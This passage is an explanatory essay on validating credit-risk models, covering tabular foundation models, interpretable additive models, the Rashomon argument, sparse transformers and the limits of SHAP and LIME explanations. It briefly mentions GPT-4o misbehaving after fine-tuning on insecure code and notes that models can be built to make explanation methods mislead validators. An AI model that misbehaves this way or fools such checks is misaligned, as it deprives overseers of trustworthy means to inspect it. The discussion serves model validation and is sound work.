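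Both remedies depend on a record of every trial. Statistical corrections for repeated testing require the number of trials, and Nikolopoulos notes that in machine learning this number is often hidden or never clearly defined. A team may forget which inputs it dropped after a quick look, or that it tried 50 random seeds and kept the best. A validator can use the stored seed to reproduce the chosen model, but can't learn from it how the other 49 runs performed. The ECB considers it best practice for a bank's systems to help track every step, criterion and choice.

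Nikolopoulos also proposes running the whole procedure on data with no pattern to find. A credit validator could adapt this by shuffling the default labels among the loans and repeating the search. The AUC on the final test should then average 0.5, and a clearly higher result would reveal a fault such as choosing the inputs before separating the test loans. Shuffling would not reveal a column that staff filled in after the borrower defaulted, because it also breaks the link between that column and the label.

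Reusing data can distort a model's estimates as well as its score. The ECB describes a common practice in which banks train a model to rank borrowers and then use the same loans to calculate a default rate for each grade. A flexible model will have partly fitted chance patterns in those loans, so its safest grades contain fewer defaulters, and its riskiest grades more, than they would with new loans. The bank may then set default rates too low for borrowers who look safe, and those rates are used to calculate its capital requirement.

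### Assumptions inside synthetic data

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, remove the bank's hyperparameter search but make the assumptions harder to find. They are neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables, and most are trained on tables generated by a program. The program draws a random rule that links inputs to labels, generates a table from it, and hides some of the labels. The network is trained to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the table. Once it has been trained on millions of such tables, a bank can give it past loans and new applications and get estimates in a single pass, without changing the network's parameters.

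Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, explain what such a network approximates. In the ideal case, its estimate for a new applicant is

P(default | applicant, loans) = Σ P(default | applicant, rule) × P(rule | loans)

The sum runs over every rule the program can draw. By Bayes' rule, P(rule | loans) is proportional to how well the rule fits the bank's loans times how often the program draws it. A rule that the program never draws gets no weight, however well it fits. The set of rules the program can draw therefore limits what can be learned from the loans, as the form of the equation does in a scorecard.

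The rules for generating synthetic training data differ between models. The first model, TabPFN, learned from data generated by random chains of cause and effect between columns and by random neural networks. TabICL added rules built from boosted trees so that its network would acquire some of the inductive bias of trees without containing any. If real defaults follow patterns that the generating program rarely produces, the model's predictions can be less accurate and its stated probabilities less reliable. Baesens and colleagues consider this an acute concern in credit, where borrowers and defaults may differ greatly from synthetic ones.

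Their benchmark is still encouraging. They compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. Recent tabular foundation models performed best on average, with the largest gains when there were few loans or few defaults. In the original data, between 6.7% and 40% of loans defaulted. The researchers tested rarer defaults by artificially reducing the share of defaulters, so the results are less direct evidence about portfolios where defaults are naturally rare, such as loans to large companies.

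The main reason given is again that it scored best, but a validator can check more than the score. If the vendor shares the generating program, the validator can draw a thousand tables and check how often they contain loan-like patterns, such as risk that rises with arrears and then levels off. Without the program, the validator can invent loan tables with a known rule and see whether the network recovers it. The bank should also ask how the vendor chose the menu. If the vendor's developers tried many menus and kept the one that did best on public data sets, the vendor has done the search instead of the bank, and the bank has no record of the trials.

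### What the form of a model can rule out

These tabular models are transformers, as are most large language models. A transformer represents each token, or in a table each cell or row, as a list of numbers, and updates the list by drawing on the others. In the standard design, the share of attention that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where q and k are lists of d numbers calculated from each token's representation. The design fixes this formula, but training sets the matrices that produce q and k, and therefore which tokens draw on which. The formula expresses no view about debt, honesty or computer security. GPT-4o had the same architecture before and after the fine-tuning on insecure code that made it misbehave.

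A review of the architecture can still rule out some behaviour. A language model that accepts 8,000 tokens at a time cannot compare the first clause of a 100-page contract with the last in a single pass. An additive credit model cannot treat debt differently for rich and poor borrowers on the log-odds scale. These limits apply to every model the recipe produces, whatever the seed, although underspecification leaves much other behaviour to chance. If a bank constrains its model so that estimated risk never falls as missed payments rise, the guarantee holds each time the model is retrained, provided that the software enforces the constraint properly. A validator can test this by raising the number of missed payments on a large sample of loans and looking for any estimate that falls.

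The effect of excluding an input is easy to overstate. A lending model with no postcode column cannot use the postcode directly, but it may infer the region from the borrower's employer or the size of the mortgage. To rule out the influence of region, the reviewer would have to show that no combination of the remaining inputs reveals it.

The architecture also cannot show that training found a sound model among those it allows. One credit model might raise an estimate from 20% to 21% at the third missed payment, and another might raise it from 20% to 60%. Both satisfy the monotonic constraint, so a reviewer must look at the curve that training produced to know which one the bank has.

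## Choosing models that people can read

In some credit models, a reviewer can read from the curve for missed payments exactly how much a third missed payment raises the estimated risk. Several researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should rest only on models that allow this, because reviewers can then check a model's logic directly instead of relying on a substitute. Rudin (2018) argued for this view in criminal justice, medicine and credit in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

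Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguishes inherently interpretable models from explained black boxes. A person can read the full calculation of an interpretable model, usually because its developers restricted it to a few rules or a short sum. In an explained black box, one model makes the prediction but is secret or too complicated to read, and a second model approximates it in simpler terms. If the approximation always matched the black box, a bank could use it to make lending decisions instead. Because it doesn't always match, some explanations are wrong, and a loan officer can't tell which ones are.

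An approximation can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can approximate one that does not. ProPublica's model therefore could not show whether COMPAS uses race.

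COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three learned rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can check those rules in seconds and can object to them, for instance because an arrest does not prove a crime.

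Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), who worked on model risk at Wells Fargo, make a similar case for banking in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*. They advise developers to start with a flexible model and then constrain it, for example by allowing fewer inputs, smoother curves or only additive effects. They also rate models out of four stars. Logistic regression gets four and an additive model gets three and a half. A single decision tree gets four for explaining one case but two and a half for its overall behaviour.

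### Reading a fitted curve

Developers can extend the additive form, with its separate curve for each input, by adding a limited number of pairs:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ sets the baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for two inputs together. Without the pair terms, this is a generalised additive model, or GAM. The explainable boosting machine is a version with pair terms that learns its curves by boosting small decision trees, taking the inputs in turn. All the trees for one input, such as income, add up to a single curve, so thousands of trees reduce to a set of graphs. The software then looks for pairs of inputs that reduce the remaining errors and keeps the most useful.

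In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with 46 curves and 10 pairs, to pneumonia patients' records. The curve for age subtracts 0.27 from the log-odds of death for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and adds 0.35 at 86. For a patient with a baseline risk of 10% and nothing else unusual, that means a risk of about 8% before 50 and 14% at 86.

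The curve's general shape agrees with medical knowledge, so a reviewer would turn to the details. Risk jumps at age 67, which the researchers tentatively link to retirement and changes in health insurance. If they are right, that part of the curve reflects American insurance in the 1990s, and a hospital in another country should not rely on it. Risk jumps again at 86, possibly because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The jump may also be an accident of the sample, since repeated training on resampled data gave more varied results at those ages. The curve falls above 100, but the data include very few patients over 95, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for a flat line there.

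The heart rate curve led the researchers to a fault in the data. The curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when they checked, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered normal readings as zero.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia records came from a project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients would die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method learned if-then rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death.

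London used the same case in his argument about accuracy. Asthmatic patients did die less often than other patients, because the intensive care they usually received was so effective. Caruana (2017) adds in a later talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. In an invented example, 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, intensive care cuts this to 8%, and 11% of other patients die. The records show only the 8% and the 11%, so a hospital that used the records to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home, where 20% would die.

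The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, though nobody could see it in them. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not know which other patterns needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

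When Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model two decades later, asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier researchers had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. In this kind of model, a doctor can delete a curve or redraw it. But a doctor who redraws the asthma curve has to find the new values elsewhere, because the records contain little data on how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care.

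### The argument from many good models

Rudin also offers a reason to expect readable models to be accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f, within some class, that satisfies

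loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

where the loss is measured on the training data and θ is a small tolerance. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Outcomes such as default are noisy, so the Rashomon set is often large.
2. A large set probably contains a simple model, provided that simple models can approximate complicated ones well.
3. A simple model therefore probably exists that is nearly as accurate as the best.

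D'Amour and colleagues found experimental support for the idea that many models perform about equally well, although they treated this as a danger. If developers find that logistic regression, trees and a neural network all score alike on their own data, the set of such models is probably large.

It is less certain that a large set of good models includes a simple one. Semenova and colleagues give an example with 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best. If 526 of the 100,000 are simple and chance alone decides which, the probability that at least one simple model is good is over 99%. They concede that the example is artificial. Simple models resemble one another, so if default risk bends sharply with income, every linear model will miss the bend. They also prove a version that doesn't assume random choice, but it requires a smooth loss and, for every complicated model,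 a simple one close to it.

Even then, the guarantee depends on losses across the whole population, which nobody can measure. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states the conclusion with similar conditions. There must be enough noise, and simple functions must represent the complex ones sufficiently well. The argument gives a bank good reason to search for a readable model but no assurance of finding one. For some kinds of rule list and scorecard, the computation needed to find the best one also grows explosively in the worst case, though finding the Broward County rules took under a minute.

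### Measured differences in accuracy

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further and claims that black boxes have no performance advantage over interpretable models. Caruana and colleagues reported AUCs for two medical tasks that partly support this:

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
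| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a form of boosting | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs did as well as the black boxes. Its lead on pneumonia may be luck, because the test set included only about 470 deaths, so each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.01. Logistic regression was less accurate, scoring 0.03 lower on the larger hospital task. On pneumonia, it scored lower partly because doctors had divided age and other measurements into bands for it. The additive model with pairs also lost about 0.01 when it used those bands.

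Results in credit scoring are similar. In 2018 the company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on that data, and her group won a prize with an additive model.

Sudjianto and Zhang simplified a small neural network trained on 16,000 mortgage records, half of them defaults. The network applied a separate linear equation to each of 62 regions of the data, some containing a single borrower. They merged the regions into three, each with its own logistic regression, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.843 for the original network, which would make the simplified model slightly worse, but the difference is below 0.01 either way. Under 1% of loans in the full data defaulted, so a bank would have to recalibrate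 the model's probabilities before using them.

In a more recent credit benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, tabular foundation models, which nobody can read, did best on average. The 2024 claim is therefore too general, and a bank has to measure the performance gap between readable and unreadable models on its own loans.

Comparing models on fixed data can also understate the benefit of readability. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the results led the team to correct the data and drop false assumptions about it, which improved accuracy significantly.

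### Faults that readers miss

Even a fully visible curve can mislead a reviewer when inputs are correlated. If debt and credit use rise together, a model can attribute all the risk to debt or split it between the two, and make nearly the same predictions either way. A reviewer of the first version might wrongly conclude that credit use is harmless. If a hospital removed asthma from a model's inputs and retrained it, the curve for wheezing might include part of asthma's effect.

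According to *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Breiman raised the Rashomon effect as a problem because it is unclear which model to interpret when many fit well. A reviewer could compare the models that fit well. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) cites algorithms that compute or estimate the whole set of such models for decision trees, additive models and risk scores. If credit use raises the risk in every good model, the reviewer has firmer grounds for believing in that effect than one model's curve can give.

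A readable formula also needs readable inputs. In their 2024 paper, Sudjianto and Zhang describe a network that compresses hundreds of purchasing habits into a few numbers. If a scorecard gave one of those numbers a coefficient of 0.4, a reviewer would understand the multiplication but not what the number represented.

People may overlook a fault. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recounts that his team believes the neural network of the 1990s had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered the risk, but the rule-based method had not, so nobody was alerted. The logistic regression that the project chose was also readable. It seems likely that it gave chest pain a protective weight too, and if so, the fault was visible and the researchers missed it. Faults are easier to overlook in larger models. The model for hospital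 readmission had 4,456 terms, and at one minute each, a doctor would need 74 hours to look at them all.

### Images and language

A weight on one pixel means little to a reader, so a readable image model has to explain its answers in some other way. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. Such a network might identify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network adds up the similarities to reach its answer. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But a neural network still calculates the similarities, so a reviewer may not know whether it compared the shape of two heads or the lighting.

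Readability has had much larger drawbacks in language models. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same pre-training loss.

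One circuit uses only nine connections to close quoted text with the right mark. One unit detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies that record to the end. A second circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Reading this circuit let the researchers predict a failure on cases they had not tested, as a reviewer can with a written theory. They saw that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

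The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting one circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team chose the three circuits it studied closely because they looked simple.

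*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The ordinary model in the comparison had only 70 million parameters. A reviewer who can explain individual weights still has to work out what they do together.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead fixes a library of concepts before training and forces the model to build its output from them, so every model trained this way uses the same vocabulary. A reviewer would still have to test whether each concept carries only what its name implies, since a variable labelled "finance" could come to carry other information during training.

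## SHAP and LIME explanations in bank validation

A bank can use a post-hoc method to explain the outputs of a model that nobody can read in full. The validator runs the unchanged model on altered versions of a loan application and turns the changes in its estimates into a score for each input. SHAP and LIME are among the best-known interpretability measures of the kind SR 26-2 allows.

SHAP and LIME each produce a short list of numbers that resembles a scorecard's coefficients. These numbers describe a single estimate that the model has already made, whereas the coefficients determine every estimate the scorecard makes.

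### How SHAP divides an estimate

SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing the gains of a joint project among its members. Each member gets their average contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined. Here the members are the applicant's inputs, and the gain is the difference between the applicant's estimate and a baseline, usually the average estimate for some group of borrowers. The score for input i is

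φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's estimate when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction with factorials is the share of joining orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a default model has two inputs, and an applicant has both heavy credit use and a recent missed payment.

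| Applicant's values used | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 0.10 |
| Credit use only | 0.16 |
| Missed payment only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.40 |

Credit use adds 0.06 if it is included first and 0.20 if it is included after the missed payment, so its score is the average, 0.13. The missed payment adds 0.10 if it is included first and 0.24 if it is included second, so its score is 0.17. The two scores sum to 0.30, the gap between the applicant and the baseline.

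The scores do not show that the two problems are worse together. Separately they add 0.06 and 0.10, a total of 0.16, but together they add 0.30. The extra 0.14 is an interaction, which Shapley's rule splits equally between the two inputs. A purely additive model could start from the same baseline and always add 0.13 for heavy credit use and 0.17 for a missed payment. Its estimates would be 0.10, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.40. The order in which the inputs are added makes no difference in that model, so this applicant's scores would again be 0.13 and 0.17. A validator who saw only those two scores could not tell which model the bank had.

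If the bank refuses anyone with an estimate above 0.25, it would approve this applicant under the interacting model after either problem was fixed, because the estimate would fall to 0.20 or 0.16. Under the additive model, paying down the credit cards would leave the estimate at 0.27, so the bank would refuse the loan again.

Calculating exact SHAP scores for n inputs requires estimates for 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, which is about two million per loan for the 21 inputs in the LendingClub data. Software therefore samples the combinations or uses shortcuts that work for decision trees.

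### How LIME fits a local model

LIME approximates the bank's model near one applicant with a model simple enough to read:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record.
2. It runs the bank's model on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight that falls with distance from the real record.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results and reports the coefficients as scores.

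In the last step, the software chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + penalty for complexity

where f is the bank's model, z is an altered copy and w(z) is its weight.

The two-input example has only four possible records. If all four count equally, the best linear fit without the penalty gives scores of 0.13 and 0.17, the same as SHAP. If each copy with one changed input gets a quarter of the weight of the applicant's own record, and the copy with both changed gets a sixteenth, the scores become 0.172 and 0.212. As the weights on altered copies shrink towards zero, the scores approach 0.20 and 0.24, which are the drops in the estimate from fixing each problem alone. The person running LIME sets the weights, and the method does not determine which setting is right.

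### Baselines and correlated inputs

SHAP scores depend on which group the applicant is compared with. For the scorecard, an input's score in log-odds is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The earlier applicant had a debt-to-income ratio of 20%, and the coefficient was 0.03. If the group is all applicants and their average is 25%, debt scores −0.15 and counts in the applicant's favour. If the group is approved borrowers and their average is 15%, debt scores +0.15 and counts against the applicant. Both scores are correct, but a comparison with approved borrowers probably suits a refusal letter better, since the applicant wants to know what distinguished them from people who got a loan.

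The calculation also has to fill in the inputs that are not in S, which is difficult when inputs are correlated. One option is to take the missing values from baseline borrowers, regardless of the applicant's other values. This can create impossible borrowers, such as someone with a $30,000 card balance and a $2,000 credit limit. The training data contained no such borrowers, but the model's estimates for them still affect the scores.

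The alternative, called conditional SHAP, takes the missing values only from borrowers who resemble the applicant on the inputs already included. This makes the combinations realistic, but an input the model never uses can receive a score. Suppose a model uses only debt, its baseline is 0.10, and it gives 0.30 to anyone with high debt. If high debt and high credit use always occur together, either one is enough to predict 0.30. Conditional SHAP therefore splits the 0.20 increase equally and gives each input 0.10, although the model ignores credit use. If the unused input were race, a validator could wrongly conclude that the model uses race, which is the mistake Rudin attributes to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

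### What validators do with the scores

Validators often begin by ranking the inputs. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest doing this after a first round of modelling, to see which inputs contribute meaningfully. A validator can calculate SHAP scores for several thousand loans, ignore the signs and average each input's scores. An implausible input near the top needs explaining. For example, a column that staff filled in only after a borrower defaulted would probably rank first.

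The validator next checks direction by plotting each loan's score for missed payments against the number of missed payments, expecting the points to rise. In an additive model with a fixed baseline, everyone with the same number of missed payments gets the same score for them, so vertical spread at a given number reveals interactions. In the two-input example, an applicant with heavy credit use and no missed payment would get a credit-use score of 0.06 from the interacting model and 0.13 from the additive one, so a second applicant's scores can distinguish models that look identical on the first. The plot needs to use the scale on which the model is additive, because a model that is additive in log-odds will show some spread in probabilities.

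Validators also compare the rankings with those of a challenger model. If the bank's trees rely mainly on the number of recent credit enquiries and an equally accurate scorecard relies on missed payments, someone should find out why. The difference may not be a fault, because many models that rely on different inputs can fit the same loans equally well. A good explanation method should show such a difference, so agreement between two models' rankings does not test the method.

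### Reasons for credit refusals

Lenders also use the scores to tell applicants why they were refused. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), from a nonprofit research centre, describes the US rules as of July 2023. Lenders had to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and it was not enough to say that the applicant had failed to meet the minimum criteria. If they charged more because of information in a credit report, they had to disclose the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. Lenders could choose their own method of identifying the reasons, did not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and were discouraged from listing more than four or five.

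In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular stressing that lenders should validate any tool they use to explain a complex model. It did not discuss particular methods or set a threshold for accuracy.

A ranked list of SHAP scores fits this format well, but a model with hundreds of inputs spreads its reasons across many small scores. Suppose income adds 2 percentage points to an applicant's estimate, and each of 12 inputs about late payments adds half a point. A ranking of individual inputs puts income first, even though late payments add 6 points in total. Many lenders already group related inputs under broader reason codes, and FinRegLab considers this particularly important for machine learning models.

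Acting on a listed reason may also leave the model's estimate unchanged. Suppose a model gives 40% to everyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their credit use, and gives everyone else 20% if their credit use is high and 10% if it is low. An applicant with a bankruptcy and high credit use gets scores of 0.25 for the bankruptcy and 0.05 for credit use, against a baseline of 10%. The lender might list credit use as the second reason, but paying down the cards would not change this applicant's estimate. Credit use gets a positive score because it would matter without the bankruptcy.

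Such a letter could still satisfy a rule that requires reasons but not advice. FinRegLab reports a debate over whether the notices should also tell people how to improve their chances. It gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. A letter naming the combination would be more accurate, but some borrowers might respond by paying down the mortgage and falling behind on other loans.

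### When the methods disagree

People who use these methods often get different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

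The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods. These were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods that use a neural network's gradients, which measure how steeply its output changes with each input. One of the four, integrated gradients, multiplies the difference between the applicant and a baseline by the average gradient along the path between them. The researchers used records of 4,937 defendants (7 inputs each), applications from 1,000 German borrowers (20 inputs each), news articles, and photographs.

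For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple people. The methods generally disagreed more on the German loans, possibly because there were more inputs to rank. For the news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed much more when they scored whole regions of a photograph, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

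Measures of agreement can make the methods look better than they are. In the data on defendants, the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs. Two lists of five drawn at random from seven would share 3.6 inputs on average, or 71% of each list.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. The scorecard's coefficients are 0.5 for each bankruptcy and −0.01 for each $1,000 of income, so a gradient method working in log-odds ranks bankruptcy first. For the applicant with an income of $60,000 and no bankruptcy, if borrowers average $90,000 and 0.1 bankruptcies, SHAP gives income +0.30 and bankruptcy −0.05. Income now ranks first, and the sign for bankruptcy is reversed. The gradient describes the effect of another bankruptcy, while SHAP compares this applicant with the average borrower. The data scientist's two explanations of the refused loan may have differed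 for a similar reason.

How people choose between explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition defeats the purpose of validation. If a model wrongly treats missed payments as a sign of lower risk, and only one of two methods reveals this, a validator who expects missed payments to raise risk would keep the explanation that hides the fault.

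Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and two used other measures, such as how closely an explanation matched the model. None described an established procedure, though the sample is small.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, with an adjustable weight. This could help if the resulting model behaves more simply around each applicant. But once developers train for agreement, a validator can no longer treat that agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are right.

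### A proof that scores can be uninformative

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to SHAP and integrated gradients however well the software calculates them. The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the estimate and the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that only adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

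Suppose two models use only income, and both give estimates that fall steadily from 25% to 15% as income rises from $30,000 to $50,000. An applicant on $40,000 gets 20% from either model. Half of the baseline borrowers are in this income range and average 20%. The other half earn over $100,000. One model gives these high earners 5%, so the baseline is 12.5% and the applicant's score for income is +7.5 points. The other gives them 35%, so the baseline is 27.5% and the score is −7.5 points. Yet a small change in the applicant's income would change both models' estimates by the same amount.

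Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, there is a model with both. Someone who looks only at the score therefore cannot reliably decide whether, for example, the estimate rises or falls with income. For any such decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that another model lacks it. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing.

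The proof requires a family of models flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than far away, such as moderately sized neural networks. It does not apply to strictly linear models. It also requires baseline borrowers outside the range under study. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring whole groups of inputs can overcome it.

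A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, one of them on credit approval, and examined 20 cases from each. They varied each input by up to a tenth of its range in both directions to see how the output changed. They then tested whether the scores could predict if raising an input would raise the output and, separately, if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data sets but failed on others.

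No method did much better than guessing on images. The sensitivity task is a simple version of looking for an input the model ought to ignore, such as the surgical ink that one network relied on. The test was hard because it varied one pixel at a time, whereas an ink mark covers many. Even so, a validator should not take a low score on part of an image as proof that the network ignores that part.

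Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the input and run the model again. If the output cannot change faster than the input, their formula for detecting a change of at least 0.01 in the output when one input moves by up to 0.05 is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ

after n random trials, or 92% after five. The cost rises steeply when inputs change together. For ten inputs at once, they calculate that over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is affordable for a credit model, but a validator who wanted to search all combinations of several hundred inputs would need some idea of where to look.

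### Tests on credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, was more favourable. It evaluated tools from seven companies and open-source versions of methods such as SHAP. The researchers built four models of credit card default from a credit bureau's records of people who applied for a card in 2011 and 2012: a logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted trees and a large neural network. The trees and the large network used 652 inputs. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

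Nobody had a complete account of the larger models to compare the explanations with, so the researchers tested what they call fidelity, a tool's ability to identify inputs that really affect the model. They changed the inputs that a tool listed as the main reasons for a high estimate and measured how far the estimate moved. They then did the same with inputs chosen at random and with inputs closely correlated with the listed ones. If the tool is good, changing the inputs it listed should move the estimate furthest.

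The best tools passed, even on the complex models. With the worst tools, changing the inputs they listed had less effect on the estimate than changing other inputs, and sometimes moved it in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on the complex models. FinRegLab reports that many SHAP-based tools did well but some did not, apparently because their software and sampling differed. A validator who writes only that the bank "used SHAP" therefore omits details of the implementation that affect the result.

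Good tools also tended to list the same inputs, though less so for complex models. Much of the disagreement came from near-duplicate inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. When the researchers grouped these, agreement improved substantially. This suggests that validators should trust "late payments" as a driver more than any single late-payment column.

Most of the 652 inputs probably matter little, so a tool can easily beat randomly chosen inputs. The comparison with correlated inputs is more demanding. A tool can also pass the test if it lists the right inputs but gets their order or the size of their effects wrong. FinRegLab states that the tools could not directly identify individual interactions in the complex models. No tool was best at every task, and FinRegLab did not set out to rank products, so a bank has to repeat the test on its own tool and model.

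One result suggests that a list of drivers may be of little help in fixing a model. The traditional way to reduce racial disparities in lending is to find the inputs that contribute most to them, then drop or adjust them. In the study, this made the models less accurate and barely any fairer. Automated searches that considered many inputs at once found models with smaller disparities and less loss of accuracy. A likely explanation is that the inputs are correlated, so a model that loses one late-payment column can use another almost as well.

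Xiao and Fu (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Post-Hoc Feature Attribution Methods on Tabular Financial Data*, write that the relative reliability of these methods in finance is still not well enough understood. Supervisors know the methods have problems, and Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, list inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations among them. Developers can also deliberately build models for which these methods produce misleading explanations.

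### The case for a narrower question

Defenders of SHAP can answer much of this by pointing to how a score is defined. A score of 0.17 for a missed payment is that input's average contribution, relative to a stated baseline, over all the orders in which inputs can be added. The figure is exactly right for the two-input model, but it does not mean that the estimate would fall by 0.17 if the payment had been made. On this view, Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP on a question it was not designed to answer. Even for the scorecard, a low income gets a positive score although raising it would lower the estimate, so it would be wrong to read a positive score as meaning that raising the input raises the estimate.

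The reply is mathematically sound, but people do read the scores in ways the proof rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival. People at banks face a similar temptation, because a validator usually wants to know what the model would do with a different applicant, and a refused borrower wants to know what to change.

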